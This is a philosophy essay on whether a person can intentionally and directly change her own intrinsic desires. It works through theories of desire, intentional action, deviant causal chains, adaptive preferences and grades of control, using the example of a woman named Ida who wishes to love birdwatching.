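# Changing one's own intrinsic desires intentionally and directly

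## What is an intrinsic desire, and what would it be to change one?

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. People gain and lose such desires all their lives, usually without trying. A child comes to love football, for example, or a retired teacher stops caring about grammar. Philosophers of action ask whether a person could also make such a change intentionally and directly, much as she raises an arm. They call this supposed ability desiring at will. The question matters to theories of practical reason because many philosophers think a person's reasons for acting come from what she wants. It also matters to predictions about agents, human or artificial, that could revise their own motives.

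Imagine a woman called Ida whose father loves birds and has watched them for most of his life. Ida does not care about birds, but she would like to want to watch them for its own sake.

### The desire that Ida lacks

Someone who wants a cup of tea tends to make one. If she has to wait, she feels an urge for it, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it, and tea seems to her a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from these effects, which nobody disputes, and then discusses the disagreement over which of them, if any, makes the state a desire.

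Philosophers also distinguish desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit." When a belief doesn't match the world, we should revise the belief, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, describe the idea as implying that giving up a desire merely because it is frustrated would be a mistake. The metaphor is contested, but it explains why Ida's indifference to birds is not an error in the way a false belief about birds would be.

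Most theorists take the object of a desire to be a state of affairs rather than a thing. A person who wants tea usually wants to drink some fairly soon, and owning a cup she never drinks would not satisfy her. Likewise, Ida would like to want to watch birds herself. Wanting birds to flourish is a different desire, which she could satisfy by sending money to a nature reserve.

A desire is intrinsic if a person wants something at least partly for its own sake. Suppose a woman wants to go birdwatching with her father. If she wants to go only because it would please him, her desire is instrumental. If she wants to be a good daughter, and keeping him company is part of being one, she has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a realizer desire, because the outing would be an instance of what she wants rather than a step towards it. Her desire to watch birds would be intrinsic only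 if she wanted to do it at least partly for its own sake. A desire can also be both intrinsic and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he sleeps badly when the child is in trouble.

An instrumental desire is easily mistaken for an intrinsic one when its further end is closely tied to the thing desired. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, gives the example of someone who wants to eat broccoli because it tastes good. This person seems to want broccoli for itself, but Shemmer suspects that the desire is partly instrumental, with the taste as the end. Similarly, if Ida went to the marsh because it calmed her, her desire to go there would be partly instrumental, and a hot bath might do just as well.

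Instrumental desires are also easy to acquire. If Ida wants her father to be pleased and comes to believe that her spending a morning at the marsh would please him, she will automatically want to go, at least if she is rational. This is not mysterious, but she is not trying to acquire a desire of this kind.

Ida wishes for a standing desire, which is a lasting disposition to have episodes of wanting with a certain content. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman 2025) contrasts a student who wants to graduate with a pregnant woman who does not usually like strawberries but one day craves them. The student has a standing desire, since she still wants to graduate while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. The craving is an occurrent desire, one that is active at the time, and it may express no lasting disposition. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that the rest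 are just tendencies to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain a good deal. For example, someone who likes to try new teas notices a new tin on a friend's kitchen counter, although she was not thinking about tea when she walked in. If a kingfisher thrilled Ida for a minute and she then forgot about birds until spring, she would have had an occurrent desire to watch it, but not the standing desire she wishes for.

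### Wanting to want

Ida already has one desire that concerns birdwatching, but its object is another desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires a central topic with a 1971 article. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) expresses his distinction by giving a first-order desire the form "A wants to X" and a second-order desire the form "A wants to want to X". A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a person who wants to want to concentrate on her work. Second-order desires also include desires to be without a desire, or to have it more or less strongly. In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced the capacity for second-order desires to people's ability to stand back and observe their own minds, which lets them approve or disapprove of what they find and want to be different.

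Someone can have a second-order desire without wanting to act on the desire it concerns. Frankfurt's example, as retold in course notes from Pomona College, is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug or have the craving move him to take it. When someone wants a desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug, wants not to want it, and takes it anyway. The addict wants to lose a desire, whereas Ida wants to gain one. She too has a second-order volition, since she would gain little from a longing for the marsh that never got her out of the house.

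Ida presumably wants to want this for her father's sake, or for the sake of the mornings they might share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that second-order desires are typically instrumental in this way. For example, a man kept awake by a drunk in the street wants not to act on his desire to shout, because he does not want stones thrown at his window. So Ida has an instrumental desire to have an intrinsic one. This is not a contradiction, since her reason for wanting to have the desire need not be part of what she would want once she had it. But the two levels are easy to confuse, and someone who confuses them may conclude that any desire Ida acquired for her father's sake would have to be a desire to please him.

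Senderowicz (2024) argues that anyone with a certain kind of non-instrumental second-order desire must already have the first-order desire she wishes for. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to Ida's case, because her second-order desire is instrumental and she plainly lacks the desire she would like to have.

### Four ways to change a desire

Changing an intrinsic desire can mean forming a new one, as Ida wants to do, or dropping one, as the unwilling addict wants to do. It can also mean making a desire stronger or weaker. A medical student who is mildly curious about anatomy may wish to be more curious, and a man who cares too much about winning at cards may wish to care less.

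Changes in a desire's strength are hard to describe because "strong" can mean several things. Burdman distinguishes how intense a desire feels, how highly the person values its object, how strongly it motivates her, how persistent it is and how often it recurs. A desire can be strong in some of these ways and weak in others. Addictive cravings do not always feel intense, and an addict can typically resist any one of them, but they return so often that abstaining is very hard. A person who longs for a war to end may think about it every day but do nothing because she believes that nothing she did would help. Someone who tries to weaken a desire might therefore weaken it in only some of these ways.

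The signs of a desire can also vary while the desire stays the same. Burdman cites an experiment in which smokers reported more craving when they expected to be able to smoke soon, and doubts that they wanted cigarettes any more than before. A parent may be more ready to help a child when wide awake than when half asleep, but the child's welfare matters just as much to the parent either way. If Ida felt more enthusiastic about birds after a good breakfast, that alone would not show that she had changed what she wants.

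### What a desire consists in

Theories of desire differ on what a desire is, and therefore on what would have to change about Ida for her to want to watch birds.

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. Lauria and Deonna remark that most philosophers since Hume have assumed some version of this theory but few have defended it in detail. The simplest version counts too many dispositions as desires, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Defenders such as Michael Smith therefore say that a person desires a thing if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, observes that an account like this identifies desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, not by any feeling. This version still faces counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis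 player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault. There are also desires that no action could serve, such as the wish never to have been born. On this theory, to gain an intrinsic desire to watch birds, Ida would have to become disposed to do what she thinks will let her watch them, and that disposition could not rest entirely on her belief that watching birds pleases her father.

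Other philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supported this view by imagining creatures that cannot act but are glad or sorry about the weather, and still seem to have desires about it. One difficulty is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and so distinct from the wanting. Another is that a depressed friend may have wanted you to get a promotion but be unable to feel any joy when you do. If the theory is correct, Ida would have to become disposed to enjoy watching birds and to mind when she could not. Her desire would consist in this disposition, but it would still be a desire to watch birds, not a desire for pleasure.

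A third group of theories ties desire to value. In the simplest version, to want something is to believe that it is good. Ida's case challenges this version, because she may sincerely believe that birdwatching is a fine way to spend a morning and still feel nothing for it. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to want something is for it to appear good to you, in a way that is closer to perception than to judgement. Stampe pointed out that a person can consistently say that she believes a thing is good although it does not seem good to her, but she cannot consistently say that she wants it although it does not seem good to her. T. M. Scanlon appeals to reasons rather than goodness. On his account, the person's attention keeps turning to considerations that appear to count in favour of the thing she wants. Animals are a problem for the whole group, because rats appear to want to get away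 from cats but do not appear to represent anything as good. For Ida to change, birdwatching would have to come to seem good or worth doing to her or, in the simplest version, she would have to come to believe that it is good.

Timothy Schroeder, later writing with Nomy Arpaly, identifies desire with a feature of the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and drives a form of unconscious learning. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a reward system in which representations of that thing count as rewards and so help produce the learning signal. Action and pleasure are usual effects of desire, not part of it. New intrinsic desires arise by association. An infant who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and whose mother's presence regularly comes before both, ends up wanting her presence for its own sake. The theory implies that a creature unable to move or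 feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way, which many people find hard to accept. Burdman adds that the theory fits best with the claim that no desire is ever conscious. For Ida, the change would be that her reward system began to respond to representations of her watching birds as rewards.

Some philosophers hold that to have a desire is to have enough of these features together, though they rarely specify how much is enough. If they are right, Ida might for a time go to the marsh unprompted and enjoy it a little, but rarely think of it at home. During that time, there might be no definite answer to whether she wants to watch birds.

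### Desire, intention and Ida's three questions

People form intentions by deciding, but wanting something does not consist in having decided on it under any of these theories. If Ida decides on Wednesday to go to the marsh on Saturday, she then intends to go, however little the prospect attracts her. Desires also range more widely than intentions. A man can want a committee to rule in his favour whatever he does, but he cannot intend it. He can want to stay in bed while he gets up and makes breakfast, but it would be inconsistent to intend both to stay in bed and to get up. Even if Ida decided to become someone who loves birds, she would only have an intention to acquire a desire, and she would still have to carry it out.

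Her wish raises three questions. The first is whether she could give herself the desire at all. The second is whether she would have done so intentionally, which on the standard account of action depends on whether a desire and a belief of hers caused the change in the right way. The third is whether she would have done so directly, as a basic action, which is an action that one does not do by doing something else. The last two questions can have different answers. If Ida spent a winter with field guides and recordings until birds began to interest her, she might have changed her desire intentionally but indirectly. If a knock on the head left her with a passion for waders, the change would have happened without any intermediate steps on her part, but she would not have done anything. *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004) reserves the term "desiring at will" for control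 over desires that is both intentional and direct.

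## When does coming to want something count as an intentional action?

Ida seems to change her desire intentionally with the field guides but not with the knock on the head. Many philosophers of action think the difference lies in what causes the change. The standard account of this kind goes back to Donald Davidson's articles of 1963 and 1973, both in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### A motive and a belief

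Davidson held that whenever a person does something for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, tastes and passing urges. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, for example, without ever thinking it would be worth doing. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action, and argued that it causes the action.

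Davidson's main argument was that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not act for that reason. Suppose Ida wants to please her father and also wants to get out of a noisy house, and a morning at the marsh would do both. If she went only because of the noise, then pleasing her father was a reason she had, but it was not why she went. Davidson thought that "because" in "she went because of the noise" marks a cause, and that anyone who denies this must explain the word some other way.

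Davidson also pointed out that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing that can be described in four ways, and his wish to turn on the light doesn't explain why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, Ida might spend the winter turning herself into a birdwatcher and letting her piano playing decline. If she never noticed the decline, she did only the first intentionally.

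Ida has a motive, since she wants to want to watch birds. She also needs two beliefs. The first is that having this desire would bring her something, such as mornings with her father, and this belief explains why she would like to have the desire. The second is that something she is doing, such as reading field guides, might give her the desire.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) describes Jane, a poor woman to whom the King has proposed. She would like to marry him for his kindness and not for his money, but she knows she would have turned him down if he had been a commoner. She wishes she loved kind men more, and would ask a witch for a spell, but there are no witches left. Jane has a motive for changing her desires and knows what the change would bring, but she knows of nothing she could do to produce it. Sinhababu calls it a sad fact of life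 that wanting to desire something doesn't directly make us desire it more.

Some philosophers dispute whether the motive has to be a desire. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) argues that desires are not normally among the reasons for which we act. A man who sells his car to save money does want to sell it, but his reason both for selling it and for wanting to sell it is that it will save him money. On this view, Ida's reason for acquiring the desire to watch birds is that she and her father could then share their mornings, and her wanting to have that desire is not a further reason.

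Both sides would say that this Ida changes her desire intentionally. They would disagree if she set out to acquire a love of birds merely because she felt like it, and saw nothing in particular to be said for it. For Davidson, a passing urge is enough of a motive to make the action intentional. The 2008 paper defines an intentional action as one done for a reason, and it counts things we do merely because we feel like it as voluntary but not done for a reason. The paper grants that the choice of definition is largely a matter of how one uses the word "intentional".

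### The right causal route

A motive and a belief can cause exactly what a person wanted without her doing it intentionally. In an example Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone dead and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. It is doubtful that the man killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that, for an action to be intentional, events must at least roughly follow the course the agent worked out when deciding what to do. This case doesn't meet that condition, because the man planned for a bullet to hit the victim and his plan didn't include a stampede.

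Davidson wasn't sure whether this dealt with the pigs, and he thought another kind of case was worse. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally. Yet, as *On deviant causal chains* points out, the climber's beliefs and desires both cause the loosening and make sense of it, which is all that a simple causal theory requires. Adding that he must have wanted to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that want might also have caused the loosening by unnerving him. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to be intentional, though he still believed that they do cause it.

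Something similar could happen to Ida. Suppose she wants to love birds as her father does, believes that a few weeks with a field guide would give her that love, and plans to start on Saturday. In the meantime, her wish makes her think about what he has and she lacks, such as a reason to get up at dawn and friends who ring him when they see a bittern. She becomes envious. People sometimes come to want what they envy others for having, and by Friday she longs to be out at the marsh. The longing remains after the envy passes. Her wish has caused the desire she wished for, but she has not opened the field guide, and the change happened to her just as the climber's nervousness happened to him.

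Ida could change her desire intentionally even by means of envy, though the method would be strange. If she knew herself well, she might look through her father's photographs to stir up her envy, expecting an interest in birds to follow.

Armstrong's suggestion gives the right answer in both of these cases, because envy was part of Ida's plan in one and not in the other. But suppose she plans to get out the photographs on Saturday, and merely making the plan reminds her so vividly of her father's mornings that she is envious by bedtime. Events then follow roughly the course she had in mind, except that they begin before she acts on the plan. It seems wrong to say that she changed her desire intentionally. Those who hold the standard account agree that it matters how the plan brings about the change. They can usually recognise a bad route, but it is hard to say in general what makes one good.

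The standard account allows that Ida changed her desire intentionally even if she would have come to like birds without making any effort. Suppose that everyone in her family takes to birds at fifty, and that she would have done so too. Davidson considered cases in which a person intentionally does something that other causes would have made him do anyway, and concluded that it is still up to the person whether he does it intentionally. So if the field guides caused the change this winter, Ida changed her desire intentionally, even though it would have changed in a few years without them.

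### Does Ida have to intend the change?

In 1963 Davidson thought that acting with an intention was just acting for a reason, and that an intention was not a separate state of mind. He later changed his view, partly because a person can intend to do something, such as build a squirrel house, and never act on it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that intentions are states in their own right. Unlike ordinary desires, they control what we do, resist reconsideration, and lead us to think about how to carry them out. While Ida merely wishes she loved birds, she may keep wondering whether to learn Italian instead. Once she intends to acquire a love of birds, she will tend to stop wondering and start working out which mornings she has free.

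Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects what he calls the Simple View, that we do something intentionally only if we intend to do that very thing. In one of his cases, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that a link between the games makes it impossible to hit both. He hits one target intentionally, since he was trying to hit it and succeeded through skill. But he was trying just as hard to hit the other, so if he intended to hit one, he intended to hit both, and it would be irrational to intend two things that he knows he cannot do together. Bratman concludes that the man hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, lists another of Bratman's arguments, which rests on the difference between what a person intends to do and what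 she does in carrying out an intention.

In 1987, Bratman proposed a weaker condition, which Shemmer adopts in his discussion of desiring at will. On this view, a person who acts intentionally must have a present-directed intention, meaning an intention about what to do now, that is suitably related to her action. Whether it is suitably related depends partly on her desires and beliefs. But she need not intend the action itself.

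Someone who tried to acquire a love of birds and a love of sailing, knowing she could never have room for both, would be much like the man with the video games. The difference between the two views also matters when a person aims at something close to a change of desire. Suppose Ida intends only to be good company for her father this winter. She expects that so many mornings at the marsh will leave her loving birds, and she would be glad if they did, but she would do nothing extra to bring it about. On the Simple View, she doesn't change her desire intentionally. On Bratman's view she may, depending on how the change relates to her desires and beliefs. If she had never thought of the possibility, neither view would give any reason to call the change intentional.

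Sinhababu thinks a suitable desire and belief are enough for an intention. On his account, a person intends something if she desires it, believes that behaving in a certain way in some situation would make it more likely, and would start to behave that way, without further reasoning, if she thought the situation had arrived. So Ida intends to acquire a love of birds if her wish and her belief about field guides would lead her to go to the bookshop in this way. Jane has no such intention, because she has no idea what to do. A person can intend something without expecting to succeed. A basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends the ball to go in, though he knows such shots rarely do.

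To change her desire intentionally, Ida may also need to know that she is changing it. Sinhababu discusses a condition of this sort from Kieran Setiya, which says that a person who is doing something intentionally must believe that she is doing it, or at least be more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or else be doing it by doing other things that meet the condition. Halfway through the winter, Ida may have no idea whether her desires are changing, but she knows that she is reading field guides, so Setiya could still say that she is changing her desires intentionally. If she formed the desire without doing anything else, she would have to be more or less aware of forming it.

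Sinhababu rejects Setiya's condition because of an imagined case. A wizard has convinced a fidgety girl called Bridget that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will sit still and only feel as if she is bouncing. A demon then arrives who eats anyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget intentionally bounces to save her life, but she is almost sure that she is sitting still. Similarly, Ida might believe that trying to like something always puts her off it. Her efforts would then make her less confident that she was coming to love birds, but if Sinhababu is right, she might still be coming to love them intentionally.

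### Guidance while it happens

According to *Two teleological creation myths*, Bratman holds that when the time comes to act on an earlier plan, a present-directed intention takes over the plan's motivating force and guides the action. David Velleman objected that this leaves present-directed intentions with too little to do. *Control* compares present-directed intentions in Bratman's account to transmission belts, and proposes control as a further function of intentions.

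To guide an action is to keep track of how it is going and adjust it. A woman who raises her arm to wave can stop halfway if she sees that the man across the street is a stranger. Ida can guide her efforts in a similar way. If recordings of birdsong bore her, she can try drawing birds instead. If she finds that she cares more about the length of her list than about the birds on it, she can leave the notebook at home. But if she could take a pill in the evening and wake up wanting to watch birds, she could guide only her swallowing of the pill and nothing that happened afterward.

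It seems too strict to require that a person guide everything up to the final result. On that condition, Ida would not change her desire intentionally by taking the pill, and perhaps not by reading the field guides either, since she cannot control the last step, from reading to wanting. A woman who posts a cheque pays her bill intentionally, although she can do nothing about the cheque once it is in the postbox. It seems enough that she guides what she does and that the rest goes more or less as she expected. The strict condition is more plausible for actions like raising an arm, where the result arrives while the person is still acting.

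### Sour grapes and character planning

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to introduce the idea of adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't get. He thought it was a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

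Suppose Ida wanted to sail round the Hebrides, but then injured her knee so badly that she could not. A year later she no longer wants to, and she remarks that boats are cramped and damp. She is probably happier for the change. But she never wanted or intended to lose the desire, she did not criticize boats in order to lose it, and she did nothing else to guide the change. Elster attributed such changes to a drive that operates without the person's awareness. A change can benefit someone without her having made it for that purpose, just as blinking protects her eyes.

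In the envy case, Ida wished for the desire she got, but the wish produced it in the wrong way. Here she had no wish to lose the desire, so no such wish could have produced the loss in the right way.

Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what he can have, but he wants his desires to fit the world and works to make them fit. After her injury, Ida might have decided that her longing for the sea was spoiling her days. If she had then sold her charts, avoided the harbour and taken up something she could do from a bench, and if her longing had faded as a result, she would have dropped the desire intentionally. Her wants at the end might be the same as in the sour grapes case, so one would have to know their history to tell whether she changed them intentionally.

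Some cases fall in between. Ida may notice that her longing to sail is fading, know that an afternoon at the harbour would revive it, and stay at home so that it will go on fading. Davidson counted intentional omissions as actions, so on his view she could be dropping the desire intentionally while doing very little. If she noticed it fading and merely didn't mind, she would not be dropping it intentionally.

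Elster came to doubt how far character planning can go. In the *Preface and acknowledgements* to *Sour Grapes*, he writes that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character, and he sees hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul. One of his reasons was that some states, such as falling asleep, are essentially by-products, which come to people only while they are aiming at something else. If loving birds were such a state, Ida's efforts might prevent it, however good her motive and however firm her intention. But if she knew this, she could plan to enjoy the walks and the company without trying to love the birds. If that worked, she would still have acquired the desire intentionally, though not by thinking about it at the time.

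### Must Ida have chosen the wish as well?

Ida wants to share her father's pleasures because she loves him, and she never chose to love him. The change may still be her doing, even though an unchosen desire drives it. If she had to choose that desire too, she would need a further desire to move her to choose it, then another to move her to choose that one, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that the standard account requires an intentional action to have the right kind of cause, but doesn't require the agent to have chosen that cause. A thirsty man did not choose to be thirsty, but he pours himself a glass of water intentionally. If an unchosen motive prevented a change of desire from being intentional, almost nothing else people do would be intentional either. Shemmer similarly regards desiring at will as just another type of action, and thinks a rational decision to form a desire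 depends on what the agent already wants in the same way as any other rational decision.

Followers of Hume can make a stronger claim. Sinhababu (2009) considers a version of the Humean theory of motivation on which reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire she already has. If this is correct, Ida could reason her way to a new desire only from one she already had.

The objection may draw some of its force from the separate question of whether anyone is ultimately responsible for what she is like. Strawson (1998) notes in *Luck Swallows Everything* that some philosophers think we are certainly free agents but cannot be ultimately responsible for what we do. Such a philosopher could say that Ida acquired her love of birds intentionally but deserves no ultimate credit for it, since it grew out of a love for her father that she did nothing to bring about.

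The regress does show that nobody can have formed all of her desires intentionally, at least on the standard account. An agent needs a desire before she can do anything intentionally, so her first desires must have come to her in some other way.

### Does the mind only set the stage?

Galen Strawson raised a different doubt, about the change itself rather than the motive behind it. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), he argued that very few of the things that happen in our minds are actions. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli 2017) sets out his arguments and replies to them.

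On Strawson's view, we can set our minds to a problem, concentrate, or clear our heads to let ideas come. He counts only these preparations and acts of will as mental actions. After preparing, we wait for something to come to mind. In one of his examples, he sets himself to think something, without knowing what, and finds that he has thought that swifts live their lives on the wing. He did not control which thought came. Even if a person decides to imagine a pink elephant, she has to wait for her imagination to supply it. Strawson compares the arrival of a thought to a dart entering the board after someone throws it, or a tree growing after someone plants it.

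Strawson was writing about thoughts, but his view extends easily to desires. Ida can go to the marsh, pay attention and keep an open mind, but she can't control whether she then comes to love birds. If she does, that event is not an action of hers.

Seli replies that this sets too high a standard for action. When a person raises her arm, her nerves and muscles move it by a process that runs on its own once begun, and Strawson himself says that much bodily movement is like this. If that disqualified an event from being an action, only acts of will and preparation would count, and raising an arm would not. Seli thinks it more sensible to distinguish what we do directly from what we do by starting such processes, and to count both as actions.

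He also considers whether Strawson's point might be that we don't know in advance exactly what we will think. Seli answers that if we did know, we would have no need to think. Ida's case differs from most thinking because she knows exactly which desire she wants to acquire.

Strawson also appeals to his own experience of thinking, which feels to him mostly like waiting. Seli suggests that Strawson's beliefs about the mind may produce this feeling, and cites a 2014 experiment by Lynn and colleagues. People usually perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and psychologists often treat this as a sign that they feel in control. In the experiment, this tendency was weaker in people who had read essays arguing against free will. The experiment involved bodily movements, so it supports a claim about thinking only indirectly, and it cannot show that Strawson's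 beliefs affected his experience. But the feeling may not matter much. A woman who trains for a year gets fit intentionally, even though she does not feel the strengthening of her heart as something she does.

Davidson's example of the light switch suggests that part of this dispute is about what to call an action. The man's action is flipping the switch, and we can describe it as turning on the light because of its effect. The light's coming on is an effect of his action and not itself something he does. Similarly, Ida's actions are the reading and the walks, and we can describe them as giving herself a love of birds because that is what they led to. The arrival of her desire need not be an action. Strawson can therefore deny that it was one, while Davidson and Seli say that she brought the desire about intentionally, without disagreeing about what happened that winter.

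They would disagree more seriously if Ida formed the desire without any reading or walks. Strawson would then count only her act of will, and any accompanying effort of attention, as things she did. The desire itself would still be something that came to her.

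## What makes a change of desire direct?

Philosophers would call it a direct change if Ida came to want to watch birds without any reading or walks, but they use "direct" in two senses. In the first, a change is direct if Ida does not make it by doing something else. In the second, it is direct if it does not come about because birdwatching has become more desirable or has come to seem so to her. Suppose she took a pill one evening and woke up with the desire. The change would not be direct in the first sense, because she made it by swallowing the pill. It could still be direct in the second sense if the pill had not first made birdwatching seem more desirable to her.

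### Doing it without doing something else

Davidson's man at the light switch flips it by moving his finger, but he doesn't normally move his finger by doing something else. Arthur Danto, who developed this idea in articles published in 1963 and 1965, would call moving the finger a basic action. He compared basic actions to things we know without first knowing something else. Some actions must be basic, because if every action required first doing something else, we could never begin to act.

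A basic action can take time and have many stages. When a woman raises her hand, neurons fire and muscles contract before it goes up. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, explains Jonathan Bennett's view that raising it is still a basic action because there is nothing else she is motivated to do in order to raise it. If Ida could form a desire as a basic action, her brain would have to change too, but she would not need to act on her brain in order to form the desire.

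A change without steps need not be a basic action, as with Ida's knock on the head. This can be true even when the person has a reason for the change. Hieronymi imagines someone who is threatened with grave harm unless he believes a certain thing, and is so frightened that he finds himself believing it. He does not believe it at will, even though he took no steps to bring the belief about.

Hieronymi also doubts that being basic matters very much. Most of us have to chop vegetables and heat oil to prepare dinner. If someone could make dinner appear just by deciding that it should, preparing dinner would be much easier for her but no more voluntary than it is for us. So if Ida's winter with the field guides isn't a case of desiring at will, it is not obvious why the same process would be one if it took only a second.

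### Bypassing value

Shemmer takes his notion of a direct action from Danto. But he and Elijah Millgram, whose case against desiring at will he criticises, both discuss a pill that gives people a desire. Shemmer accepts that this change isn't direct in Danto's sense, because the person has to swallow the pill first. He says the change is still value-independent, meaning that the new desire doesn't come about through a change in how desirable its object is, and that this is the feature of direct changes that matters to the argument.

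Value matters to Millgram because he thinks a desire can give someone a reason to act only if it rests on something further. On his view, desires rest on feelings of pleasure, which are our best guide to what is desirable. If he is right, Ida's desire to watch birds ought to depend on whether watching them is worthwhile, no matter how many steps she takes to acquire it.

Not every pill would produce a value-independent change. Suppose one pill made birdsong delightful to Ida, and after a few mornings of listening she wanted to hear more of it. Her desire would have changed because birdsong now gave her pleasure, so the change would depend on value, as Millgram expects. A different pill might bypass value by leaving birdsong as dull to her as before and simply giving her the desire to hear it. Shemmer makes a similar point about belief. If a person's desires followed her beliefs about what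 is good, and she could believe things at will, she could change her desires by changing those beliefs, but he would not call that a direct change of desire.

This distinction is harder to draw on some theories of desire, such as Stampe and Oddie's, on which wanting something is its appearing good to you. On their theory, a pill that makes Ida want to watch birds must also make birdwatching appear good to her. The change can still be value-independent, because that appearance is the desire itself and not its cause, as long as the appearance wasn't caused by an earlier change in the value of birdwatching or in how good it seemed to her.

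### How much control?

Even if Ida can affect her desires, she may have very little control over them. William Alston distinguished several grades of control in a 1988 article about belief, summarised in the course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011). We have basic control over things we can just do, such as raising an arm. We have immediate but non-basic control over things we can do right away by doing something else, such as opening a door. We have long-range control over things like lowering our weight, which takes many separate efforts over a considerable period, with other activities in between.

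Alston also seems to assume that a person controls a result only if she usually succeeds when she tries to produce it. Otherwise she just has some influence over it. People who want to hold a certain belief can seek the company of believers, avoid evidence against it or try hypnotism. Alston denies that this gives them long-range control, because such efforts very rarely produce the belief they want.

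Smythe (2016) applies these grades to desire and claims that people lack basic control over what they want. Ordinary experience seems to support him. A man who doesn't want to go to his sister's wedding, but wishes he did, usually can't change this just by deciding to. He might do better by thinking about who will be there. If this reliably worked within a few minutes, he would have immediate but non-basic control over his desire. Ida would have the same kind of control if she had a fast, reliable pill. If she uses field guides, she has long-range control only if that sort of effort usually works, so her success in one winter would not prove that she had it.

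People sometimes say things like "I decided to want this job," which seem to be counterexamples to Smythe's claim. Alston considered similar cases about belief and suggested that people who seem to believe something at will have often done something else, such as resolving to act as if it were true. Likewise, the person who decided to want the job may have decided to apply for it and to stop thinking about other jobs. Someone could form these intentions without wanting the job any more than before. This reply shows that such reports are weak evidence of basic control, but not that nobody has ever had it.

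*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* criticises Alston for confusing how long something takes with whether a person's efforts cause the result or make it up. Writing a dissertation takes years, but the person's efforts make up the writing, whereas dieting causes weight loss. Most of Ida's methods resemble dieting. Turning her attention to the good points of birds every morning would also at most cause the desire, as long as she has to direct her attention there. On Scanlon's account, wanting something partly consists in having one's attention drawn to considerations in its favour, but he has in mind attention that keeps returning to them by itself.

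The handout also attributes to Alston the assumption that a person controls something only if she can both do it and refrain from doing it. If Ida could give herself a love of birds but could never get rid of it, she would not meet this condition, though she might still be able to form the desire at will. To refrain from wanting to watch birds, she only needs to be indifferent to them; she doesn't have to want to avoid them.

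Smythe's claim is about people as they are, and it leaves open whether some other kind of agent could have basic control over its desires. Bernard Williams observed that it is only a contingent fact about us that we can't blush just by deciding to. He thought our inability to believe at will was different, because a belief is supposed to represent reality and nobody could knowingly adopt one regardless of whether it was true. Those who deny that Ida can desire at will may think her inability is contingent, like our inability to blush at will, or more than contingent.

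### Reconsidering birds and managing oneself

Hieronymi distinguishes two ways in which we control our beliefs. In evaluative control, a belief changes as we reconsider the question it answers. For example, a woman who thinks it will take forty-five minutes to drive to the airport changes her mind when she learns that she must leave at rush hour. In managerial control, we manage our beliefs as we might manage a car or a coffee cup, by doing something that we expect to have the effect we want. For example, someone can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home safely through a storm. She would sleep better if she believed that they had, so she calls them.

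The two kinds of control involve different reasons. Anyone who is convinced by evidence that the friends are home thereby believes that they are. The fact that the belief would help her sleep shows only that it would be a good belief to have, and she can be fully convinced of that without believing that her friends are safe.

Hieronymi's main argument is that removing the steps would not turn managing a belief into believing at will. Bennett imagined the Credamites, who can sometimes will themselves to believe something and who then forget doing so. Hieronymi grants that they bring themselves to believe as a basic action. But a Credamite's reasons for doing this concern whether the belief would be good to have, and once he has the belief, he has to answer for whether it is true. She concludes that bringing oneself to believe is different from believing, however quickly the belief follows.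 She argues the same about intention, although intentions do not aim at truth.

*Attitudinal Control* argues that we control our beliefs and intentions when we revise them directly for reasons, and that this evaluative control is in important respects more fundamental than our voluntary control over our actions.

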